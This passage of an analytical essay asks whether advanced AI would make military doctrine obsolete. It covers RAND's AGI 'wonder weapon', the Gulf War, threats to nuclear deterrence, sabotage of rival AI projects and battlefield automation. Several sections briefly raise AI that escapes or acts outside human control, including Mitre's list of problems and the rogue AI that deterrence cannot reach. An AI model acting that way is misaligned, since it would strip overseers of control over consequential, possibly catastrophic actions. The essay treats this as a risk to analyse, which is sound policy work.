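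Researchers have measured only the beginning of this chain. They have observed algorithmic efficiency rising, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much research their systems now do. Aschenbrenner forecast that AI engineers with some blind spots would make research 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027. The systems of October 2026 resemble that description, but Epoch's index shows no clear acceleration. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's dated forecasts against events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

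The tenfold figures are conjecture. Nobody has seen AI speed up a whole branch of engineering tenfold, and weapons differ from medicines in ways that could make their development faster or slower. An army can skip clinical trials, but it needs thousands of copies of a new weapon, and it faces an enemy who is trying to make that weapon fail.

### The arithmetic of obsolescence

The effect on doctrine depends on the assumed speed-up. If an armed force revises its doctrine every T years and technology advances k times faster than usual, k × T years' worth of ordinary change occurs between editions. For example, a tenfold speed-up would fit 50 years' worth of change into a five-year revision cycle.

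How outdated a manual becomes in fifty years depends on the period. Between 1895 and 1945 armies acquired tanks, aircraft and atomic bombs, but according to Bacevich, American ground combat changed little in the four decades after 1945.

At ten times the usual speed of development, the force would need a new edition every six months to keep the change between editions down to five years' worth. The American procedure takes 300 days, during which about eight years' worth of ordinary change would occur. An AI could draft the text in minutes, but it could shorten the months of comment and negotiation only if the services let it negotiate for them.

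The k × T calculation also assumes that every stage of development speeds up by the same factor. A new design belongs in doctrine only after testing, production and training. A hypothetical weapon might need ten years: three for design, two for testing, three for mass production and two for troop training. The table shows what happens if some of these stages run ten times faster.

| Stages that run ten times faster | Years to field the weapon | Overall speed-up | Ordinary change in a five-year revision cycle |
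|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 5 years |
| Design | 7.3 | 1.4 | 7 years |
| Design and testing | 5.5 | 1.8 | 9 years |
| Design, testing and production | 2.8 | 3.6 | 18 years |
| All four | 1 | 10 | 50 years |

Faster design alone would help little, because the weapon would still take seven years even if design took no time. At the other end of the table, the two years of training account for the whole difference between 18 years of change and 50. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would shorten production, and autonomous weapons would require less training, although commanders would still have to learn what the weapons could do.

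These figures are for generations of weapons developed one after another. A rich country could run several programmes side by side and field something new every year, even if each programme took seven years. But it would then need more test ranges and factories, and its soldiers would have to learn a new weapon every year, so a shortage of capacity for testing, production and training would still limit its pace.

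Software, by contrast, needs almost no production, and a force can install it overnight on drones or missiles it already owns. Doctrine for cyber operations or drones could therefore go out of date years before doctrine for tanks.

### RAND's wonder weapon

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, considered an extreme case of such software in a February 2025 paper, and Mitre presented their argument to a Senate subcommittee the following month. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a model that could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of humans, at the touch of a button. He posed this as a question for planners, not a prediction. He worried that AGI might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", such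 as a tool so good at finding flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that a single attack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind.

Such a weapon would avoid the production stage and most of the training, but testing would still be a problem. Its owner could rehearse against copies of the enemy's networks, but the real ones might differ, and the first full test would be the attack itself. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay in which the political scientist James Fearon raises the same difficulty for a disarming strike on a nuclear power.

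Mitre described four other problems. AGI might shift the balance of power more gradually, for instance by changing whether hiding or searching has the advantage, or whether large numbers beat precision. It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons. It might act on its own, outside human control. The race to build it might also cause a war if one government believed another was about to gain a decisive lead.

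The wonder weapon and the gradual shift call for different preparations. If a wonder weapon is possible, being first matters enormously. In a video for RAND, Mitre advised the government to look for possible routes to one and to plan for the chance that China gets ahead. On the gradual shift, he told the senators that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than making the breakthrough. Doctrine would matter much more in a gradual shift, because adoption depends heavily on finding new methods and reorganising to use them.

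### The Gulf War as a model

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead of a few decades matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. By his count, the coalition still had only 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He credits the coalition's technology, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust.

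In *Victory Misunderstood*, the defence scholar Stephen Biddle (1996) gives a lower count of 240 coalition dead among 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Malkasian (2021) puts the usual figure in earlier wars at two to five in every hundred. Analysts had tried hard to predict the coalition's losses, but the best published forecast was too high by a factor of three, and most by a factor of more than ten. They were forecasting a war with existing weapons against a known enemy, which is much easier than forecasting one with superintelligence.

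Biddle doubts that technology alone can explain the result. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing. At least 600 of them belonged to divisions that fought back, while the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. The US Marines attacked mainly in 1960s tanks, which lacked the thermal sights or modern armour of the Army's M1A1s, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s almost always lost mock battles against a skilled opposing force with simulated T-72s, the tank that Iraq's Republican Guard used.

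He found a better explanation in the battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, American cavalry destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and the piles were visible from thousands of metres away and could not stop a modern tank round. Iraqi outposts gave no warning, so many tanks were probably empty or short of crew when the attack began. Some crews ran to air-raid shelters because they thought aircraft were bombing them. The Americans arrived in good order and hit with 85 per cent of their shots.

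Analysts had reconstructed the battle vehicle by vehicle, which let them fight it again on a computer and change one thing at a time.

| Change to the simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get warning but do not dig in | about 2 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and air supremacy | 40 |
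| Americans arrive strung out | more than 25 |

Fifty vehicles would have been over 70 per cent of the American force. The technology was devastating only when the Iraqis made at least one of these mistakes and the Americans fought well. Biddle concludes that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little between armies of equal skill.

Other scholars give either factor more weight. John Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy*, thought the war mainly showed how easy it is to overrun an enemy with little leadership, planning or morale. Daryl Press held that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough to win. Biddle also relies heavily on simulations of one battle in open desert, and he acknowledges that simulation is not reality. Still, his evidence counts against using the Gulf War as Aschenbrenner does. The coalition may have been 20 or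 30 years ahead, but a competent enemy with Iraq's old tanks could probably have inflicted heavy losses on it.

AI complicates this conclusion because it might supply skill as well as weapons. Better tank sights did not improve the judgment of the coalition's officers. A force with superior AI might plan better, make fewer mistakes and notice more of its enemy's. But a weak army could learn from even a mediocre AI to dig its tanks in and to treat silence from an outpost as a warning. If such basic competence becomes easy to acquire, a future army like Iraq's might be harder to beat, even for an opponent with much better AI.

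Rivals also learn from a defeat like Iraq's. China treated the war as a warning to modernise and reform its forces, according to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018). It has had more than three decades to do so. If progress were ten times faster, a gap of the same size might open in three years.

### The slow spread of general-purpose technologies

Ding and Dafoe (2021) compare AI to electricity in *Engines of Power* and think it is a mistake to treat AI like a new weapon. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it has many uses, keeps improving for decades, and brings its full benefits only when other technologies change around it. Factories saved little energy when they just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The main gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which meant redesigning how power was distributed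 throughout the factory.

Armed forces went through a similar process. Inventors had produced the electric dynamo by 1871 and the steam turbine generator by 1884. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, but armed forces were still expanding their use of it between the wars. Its military uses eventually included wireless, searchlights, submarine propulsion and aiming guns. Electricity also made civilian industry more productive, which let countries make more weapons.

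Ding and Dafoe conclude that the benefits go to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry, whether or not their country made the first breakthrough. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to take full advantage of them. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. By this reasoning, a few months' lead in AI would matter less than the ability to use AI across a whole economy. The country with the better AI might not have the greater capacity to build. By Aschenbrenner's own figures, China added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

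The delay may be shorter for human-level AI than it was for electricity, however. Engineers had to work out how to redesign factories around electric motors, but human-level AI could do much of the equivalent work itself, such as rewriting old software, reorganising a supply system or preparing training courses. Aschenbrenner points out that a company would need to train only one AI researcher and could then copy it, and the same would be true of an AI staff officer or instructor. He also expects competition to remove human barriers in military production, even if society keeps them elsewhere.

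AI cannot remove every delay this way. Old ships and tanks stay in service for decades, and commanders have to trust a system before they reorganise their forces around it. An armed force that adopts AI slowly could keep its manuals in line with its own equipment, but the manuals also have to work against the equipment of an enemy that may adopt AI faster.

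## Whether advanced AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A country whose nuclear deterrent stops working could lose its cities or have to obey an enemy that no longer fears it, which is worse than the lost battles that may follow from an outdated manual on tank tactics. Deterrence also limits what a lead in other weapons can achieve. A nuclear-armed country that is 30 years behind in tanks and aircraft can still refuse to surrender, as long as it can destroy its enemy's cities in return. The prediction that a small lead in AI would decide a war between great powers therefore depends on whether AI could take that ability away.

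### What an attacker would have to do

As Brodie argued in 1946, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why this matters in a March 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Winter-Levy said that in disputes between nuclear powers, the side more willing to risk nuclear war tends to win, whatever the balance of wealth and weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage on matters that Russia cares about enough to threaten escalation.

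Countries protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China put some missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. To defeat a second strike, an attacker could destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also cut the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles in flight. A combination might be enough, since good missile defence could intercept the few missiles that a first strike missed.

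An AI that could defeat nuclear deterrence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat any rival, including a nuclear-armed one, with acceptable losses. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence because whoever has it first will gain such an advantage. The paper sets two conditions for gaining it. The leader's military capability would have to advance so fast that rivals had no time to build their own superintelligence or interfere with the leader's. The new capability would also have to undermine a nuclear power's threat to retaliate.

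Human-level AI might well not give a country an advantage quickly enough to defeat deterrence. Katzke and Futerman think a country might benefit from it mainly by spreading it through the economy, which rivals could do too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar point using imaginary levels of capability. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country with a level 15 AI, but perhaps not a country with a level 29 AI. Rivals can also steal a finished model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only the top level would reliably stop a determined and well-funded state.

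The two conditions are also harder to meet together than separately. Most of the proposed ways to defeat nuclear retaliation need satellites, underwater drones or interceptors, which take years to build and which rivals can detect before they are ready. Software alone would be quicker, but it cannot destroy the submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear-armed submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines instead. Low-frequency sound travels far underwater but gets distorted on the way, and shipping keeps adding noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

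AI might help find submarines by combining many weak clues. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it, and its movement can leave a faint wake that satellite radar may detect. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed recent case that this could work. He imagines large constellations of satellites, some with radar and some with lasers that can detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found. The US Navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s is a partial precedent, but those boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

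Winter-Levy doubts that better analysis would be enough. Underwater drones have limited endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away, and an attacker would need enormous numbers of them, some in waters the defender patrols. The defender can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers or keep its boats close to home. The attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same time, because one that escapes could carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

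Truck-mounted missile launchers are a more promising target. Governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI would have plenty of pictures to train on. The AI would only need to narrow down each launcher's location, because in most unclassified studies the attacker destroys the whole area where a launcher might be, and a smaller area takes fewer warheads.

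The attacker's main difficulty is that a launcher can move before a weapon arrives. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that the attacker has to track the launcher that whole time, and that a photograph an hour old may show only where it used to be. The defender also has cheap remedies. Lalwani suggests decoy trucks and netting over roads, and Winter-Levy adds that the launchers could drive faster. In a crisis, the defender could shoot down the satellites tracking them, though that would be highly provocative.

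### Missile defence

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defence has to detect the launch, predict the path of a warhead travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell it apart from decoys and hit it. Better software could improve every part of this defence except the interceptor itself, and AI might also design cheaper and more agile interceptors. But Lalwani says today's American defences would probably stop a single missile but would do far worse against a large salvo. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

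Pimpale thinks AI could change the price of missile defence. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender has to outspend the attacker. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender could spend less than the attacker. But that is a hundredfold cut, and he forecasts a tenfold cut for the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the defender would still have to deal with decoys.

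Even the tenfold figure is uncertain. Pimpale finds that the direct cost of products and launches is 31 to 51 per cent of spending at two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. The rest is research and administration, much of it desk work. If AI did all of that for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper components. Pimpale argues that components would become cheaper, because a device that satellites use to measure their own orientation can cost over $100,000 and may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. This may be right for small electronics, but tens of thousands of interceptors would still have to be launched into space.

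Even a perfect defence against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a country could try to smuggle weapons in before a war.

### Command networks and unknown weapons

A cyberattack on nuclear command would need less new hardware than any other way of defeating deterrence. In the United States, more than 150 systems detect attacks, inform leaders and carry their orders. If an AI found enough flaws in such systems, its owner might disable the enemy's early warning or delay the order to retaliate. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but he cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws as a sign that AI could confuse or slow one. A short delay could give the attacker time to destroy submarines and trucks,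 if it knew where they were.

These networks are probably among the best protected in the world, and governments will use AI to defend them too. Some parts use different software from the rest or no digital technology at all, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. To be ready to strike, the attacker would have to stay hidden inside the networks for a long time, and discovery could itself cause a crisis. Testing the attack would be even harder than testing Mitre's wonder weapon, because a rehearsal on the real networks would look like the start of a nuclear attack.

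Destroying a country's leadership might not prevent retaliation. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order a nuclear response. The commander opens it if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be dead.

The remaining possibility is a weapon that nobody has thought of. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who are affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains why AI might find one. They estimate that a team of human experts might spend a million dollars developing one long-shot idea for breaking codes, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At that price, a search is worth running even if almost every attempt fails,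 because one success is enough. They add that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer might discover.

This reasoning works best when answers are easy to check. A computer can quickly confirm that a code-breaking method works, but it can't confirm that a new sensor will find every submarine in the Atlantic. A new weapon also has to obey physics, and its owner usually has to build it. These are reasons to expect warning, though they can't rule out a surprise. Nobody can give a well-founded probability for a weapon without knowing what it is.

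### How certain an attacker would need to be

David Tan, a finance scholar, gives a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, attacking costs I. With probability π, the strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal and wins a prize worth V. With probability 1 − π it fails, and retaliation does damage D to the attacker. Waiting is worth zero, because both countries carry on as before. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the smallest prize that would justify an attack is:

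V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If a strike has a 10 per cent chance of success, V* is 910, so the prize would have to be worth about nine times the damage from retaliation. If the chance is 90 per cent, V* is about 12. Deterrence therefore weakens well before an attacker can be certain of success.

A 90 per cent chance is still hard to reach when the attacker has to find every weapon. Suppose the enemy has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is only about 60 per cent, which gives a V* of about 68. For a 90 per cent chance overall, the attacker would need about 99 per cent for each submarine, before counting the trucks and silos.

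The formula leaves out several things that matter to a real government. Leaders would not know π, and they could not test an estimate of it. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A strike might also partly succeed, leaving the target country a few warheads to retaliate with, whereas Tan allows only complete success or complete failure. The formula also has no term for moral revulsion. Pimpale expects more accurate missiles to weaken that restraint, because they would allow smaller warheads and might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands.

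The assumption that waiting is safe matters even more. It is reasonable in a calm standoff, but in a crisis each side may fear that the other is about to strike. Suppose a strike has a 50 per cent chance of success, so that V* is 102. If the country also believes that waiting carries a 50 per cent chance of an attack with a value of −100, waiting is worth −50 instead of zero, and V* falls to 2. An AI system that made both sides feel vulnerable could therefore be dangerous even if neither could carry out an effective first strike.

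### Why Tan thinks an AGI race lacks this restraint

In Tan's model of the race to human-level AI, the catastrophe is an AI that escapes control and ruins everyone, so staying out of the race gives no protection if the rival deploys such an AI. The cost D appears in the payoffs for both deploying first and coming second, so it cancels out. The threshold for deploying first is then I / ((1 − 2S)π), where π now means the chance that the AI is safe and S is the loser's share of the benefits, which Tan takes to be close to zero.

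The table compares the two thresholds when I is 1 and the loser of the AI race gets nothing.

| Chance of success or safety (π) | Prize needed for a first strike, D = 100 | Prize needed for a first strike, D = 1,000 | Prize needed to deploy AI first, any D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 9,010 | 10 |
| 50% | 102 | 1,002 | 2 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 112.2 | 1.1 |

A first strike becomes less attractive as the expected damage from nuclear war grows, but in the AI race Tan describes, the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not make countries less willing to deploy AI. He uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which countries deploy AI despite an expected loss.

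This depends on comparing deployment with letting the rival deploy. If neither side deployed, neither would suffer the catastrophe, so D would not cancel. Tan accepts that the situation is different before a race begins, and cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable if the feared disaster is bad enough.

He also assumes that the winner of the race will dominate the loser completely, including militarily, so the loser has no second strike. His model therefore can't show that AI would defeat deterrence, because he assumes that it would. If the loser kept its nuclear forces, it would also keep its independence and could go on developing its own AI. With S at 0.4, the threshold for deploying first would be five times higher, and with S at 0.5 it would be infinite. Whether submarines stay hidden would thus affect how recklessly countries race, as well as what happens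 afterwards.

### Preventive attacks on AI projects

A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to act before that happens. Katzke and Futerman argue that the main reason for racing to build superintelligence is therefore also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, China and Russia should see an American project to build it as a threat to their survival. They might attack the data centres or chip factories first, with cyberattacks, ordinary missiles or even small nuclear weapons. Such an attack could start a nuclear war, but an attacker might hope to keep the fighting limited because the United States would also want to avoid one.

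Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a country to race without much risk of this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves. They consider a project of the necessary scale unlikely to stay secret, and they note that the leader might lose a close race.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to turn the same danger into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals by other means, such as much better drones or a cyberweapon that could destroy infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic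 monopoly" could defeat the nuclear weapons too, perhaps by detecting submarines hidden in the ocean or by building a missile defence that worked.

Enthusiasts for an AI lead often conflate subnuclear dominance with the ability to defeat nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War would at most support a claim of subnuclear dominance, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Such dominance would still make much existing doctrine for land, sea and air combat obsolete, but a nuclear-armed loser could limit what the winner did next.

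Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to prevent a strategic monopoly by sabotaging any project that comes close to one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin by spying on the project and might then secretly sabotage the training of a model. If that failed, it might openly launch cyberattacks on the computers or their power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, and threats against other targets would be the last resort. Because every country could expect to be sabotaged, none would risk trying for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists and that governments need to recognise and manage it.

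A state could bury its data centres to protect them from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost would rise into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and cooling would be difficult. Insiders and hackers could still compromise the site, and a rival could sabotage it before it opened. These are good reasons to think that hiding a huge project would be hard today. If training powerful AI comes to need far fewer computers, the threat of sabotage will be much weaker. For that case, Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would check a facility without revealing its secrets, but they admit that the idea is speculative.

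Rivals would also have trouble deciding when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, but companies have been handing their research over to AI gradually, so there may be no obvious moment when a project becomes intolerable. Inspections and agreed rules might help. The companies closest to building superintelligence also sell ordinary AI services, which casts doubt on Katzke and Futerman's view that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI.

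If a country waits for clear evidence, sabotage may come too late. Pimpale argues that it works only early, because once the leader has a large enough advantage, the dangerous AI already exists. The threat of sabotage is also a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, while one whose AI project is sabotaged can repair the damage and try again. Its rivals may therefore have to sabotage it repeatedly.

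An attack could also cause the war its planners hoped to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step of escalation would mean, improve their cyberattacks so they don't need missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. Generous and colleagues are less sure that anyone knows where the limits are. They ask how seriously a country would take an attack on its AI infrastructure, and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets if their systems supported military operations. The answers might depend on how much the country's armed forces relied on the AI.

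History gives some hope of restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, China tested its first bomb in 1964, and the two countries have deterred each other since. But American leaders could be fairly confident that a few Chinese bombs would not destroy their own deterrent. Without that confidence, a government that believed the strongest claims about superintelligence would have more reason to attack.

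### Submarines and the two clocks

Generous and colleagues worry that deterrence could fail in ways other than a successful first strike. AI might make an attack hard to trace, such as one using a slow-acting disease or a sophisticated cyberattack, and a country can't retaliate if it doesn't know who attacked. AI might also turn a small crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between. And an AI outside human control might not respond to threats at all. Even a perfectly hidden fleet of submarines would not deter an untraceable attack or a rogue AI.

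For the nuclear forces themselves, they describe the problem as two clocks that have always run roughly together. One measures how fast a country develops its defences, and the other how fast science gives enemies new options. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. Construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If science sped up tenfold, those 11 years of construction would see 110 years' worth of change at the ordinary pace.

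To show that AI can speed up science this much, Generous and colleagues compare its results with past rates of progress. Programs that predict protein shapes improved from about 14 to 32 per cent accuracy on the hardest cases between 1994 and 2016, and at that pace they would not have matched Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than older methods, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. Another AI system proposed nearly 400,000 new stable materials, whereas researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year.

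These results are impressive, but they come from fields where AI did unusually well, so they are little evidence of its average effect. In each case the AI replaced a calculation or a search, and none of the results made it much faster to build a ship or put a satellite in orbit. An attacker, too, would therefore be slow to exploit a discovery, unless it took the form of software or could use weapons the attacker already had.

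Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying existing weapons would always be enough. They would prefer many ways to retaliate, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race. Having many options would at least avoid relying on one submarine design to stay hidden for more than half a century.

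### Why deterrence may hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, mainly because an attack fails if even a few of the defender's weapons survive. A defender with much worse AI can still make the attacker less certain of success by using decoys, netting and spare command posts. Attackers and defenders have been responding to each other's moves in this way for about 80 years. Winter-Levy allows that a sudden advance could briefly give the attacker an advantage, as American submarine tracking did in the Cold War, but even then the United States could not have destroyed every Soviet weapon.

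The case that deterrence would survive is weaker if AI advances so fast that the defender has no time to respond. Lalwani says such a fast takeoff could significantly change the assessment. But a defender that already has decoys and spare systems would have less to do at short notice, and the attacker would still need time to build satellites and interceptors. Deterrence seems most at risk if one country keeps a large lead for the several years needed to build them from new designs, while its rival neither catches up nor interferes.

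Edward Geist of RAND goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that AI may help those who hide more than those who search. In a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) writes that Geist thinks the limits of reasoning under uncertainty make total awareness impossible. Even a more intelligent system depends on sensor data, which an enemy can corrupt. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines" that combine fake images with false radio and radar signals. An attacker facing convincing fakes could never be sure it had found everything. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents this as the cautious alternative to the fears of Hendrycks and colleagues.

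Hendrycks and colleagues, however, include a fog-of-war machine in their list of possible superweapons. A country could use fakes to hide preparations for an attack as well as its submarines. Fakes might also convince a government that an attack had begun when it hadn't. Geist argues persuasively that finding every weapon would be difficult, but widespread deception could still make hurried decisions dangerous.

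Governments may also react to AI long before it can defeat anyone's deterrent. Pimpale expects frightened countries to build more weapons and to rely more on launching at the first warning of attack. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues argued that a country is more likely to accept risky automation if it fears losing its ability to retaliate. Horowitz (2026) still finds that nuclear powers seem less likely to use AI in ways that raise the risk of machine-speed escalation when they are more confident in their second strike. A country that wants its rival to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions therefore has a reason not to threaten that rival's missile-carrying submarines and trucks.

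## Combat too fast for human commanders

AI could make doctrine obsolete without any new weapon, by making decisions faster than people can. Much of any doctrine manual is about how people make decisions together. A commander chooses what to do, a staff turns the choice into orders, and subordinates carry them out and report back. If software made most of those choices in fractions of a second, the manuals would no longer describe how the force acts.

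Military writers often explain the value of speed with the OODA loop, American colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. A fighter observes the situation, orients himself, decides and acts, then starts again. Whoever completes the loop faster can act before the opponent has made sense of the previous move.

### The battlefield singularity

In an article that apparently dates from 2016, Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected AI to accelerate combat until it reached a "singularity". At that point, humans could no longer keep up with the changing battlefield and would have to hand over most decisions to machines.

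In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania described this line of Chinese thinking to American readers. Some PLA writers expected people to move from being "in the loop", where they take part in each decision, to being "on the loop", where they supervise and keep the final authority. Machines would do most of the fighting, and people would plan, administer and command. Kania found no agreed PLA view and no formal military AI strategy. She traced much of the enthusiasm to 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. PLA strategists took the match as evidence that a machine could handle something as complex as a battle. Unlike commanders in battle, however, Go players take turns, see the whole board and don't have to deal with jammed communications.

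In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre considers how AI could change military organisation. A commander can direct only a few subordinates, so armies usually group three to five units into a larger one at each level. With four subordinates per leader, an order to about 1,000 soldiers must pass through five levels. Removing just one level overstretched commanders in the Pentomic division. An AI could direct a thousand drones at once, each moving separately, so companies and battalions might only hinder it. Scharre fears that people would still choose whether to start a war but might be unable to control its escalation or stop it. He thought this would take decades, if it happened at all.

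Unlike Vernor Vinge's singularity, the battlefield singularity needs only fast AI, and Kania uses "AI" to mean narrow systems built for particular tasks. People could understand such a battle quite well before and after it, but not while it was happening. A military staff could therefore test the machines and write rules for them in advance, which would be impossible if every existing model of war had failed.

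### The PLA Daily essay on AGI

Some Chinese scholars expect much less change. Jia and Wang (2020), in *The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance*, describe AI as a tool for processing data by explicit rules. They argue that it speeds up Boyd's loop, makes unmanned weapons cheaper and helps forces fight as dispersed networks. In their view, this improves existing networked forces and leaves nuclear deterrence intact.

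In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, Rong and Hu (2025) argue that AGI is different from earlier military technologies because it would react faster and know more than any person and, above all, because it would speed up science. They also expect it to give autonomous weapons speed and numbers that are hard to defend against. They are disputing the common opinion that large AI models only improve existing weapons and that people may be overrating AI as they once overrated cyberweapons. They think it misleading to call AI merely an "enabling" technology because armed forces already use it for so many jobs, from intelligence analysis to training. Both belong to China's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

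Rong and Hu's best point is about science, but it depends on the tenfold acceleration that Aschenbrenner and others have only conjectured. The rest of their reply is weaker. Electricity also had many military uses, and a faster, cheaper weapon is still only an improved weapon. A swarm that no defence could stop would be revolutionary, but they assert, without showing how, that AGI would produce one.

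Rong and Hu then ask whether a war fought entirely by machines would still be a war, and whether a country might win in simulation before the fighting began or change an enemy's will without bloodshed. They answer that the form of war may change but its essence will not. Bloody or not, war will still force an enemy to submit and cause collateral damage. They therefore keep coercion in the definition of war but seem willing to treat bloodshed as optional. The newspaper's editor is more conservative, writing in a note above the essay that technology has changed neither the violence of war nor its coercive purpose.

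Rong and Hu also insist that AI must stay under human control, but they recognise that AGI will deter enemies much less if it may not fire weapons on its own authority. They also recognise that granting this authority would let machines decide who lives and dies, and they leave the question open.

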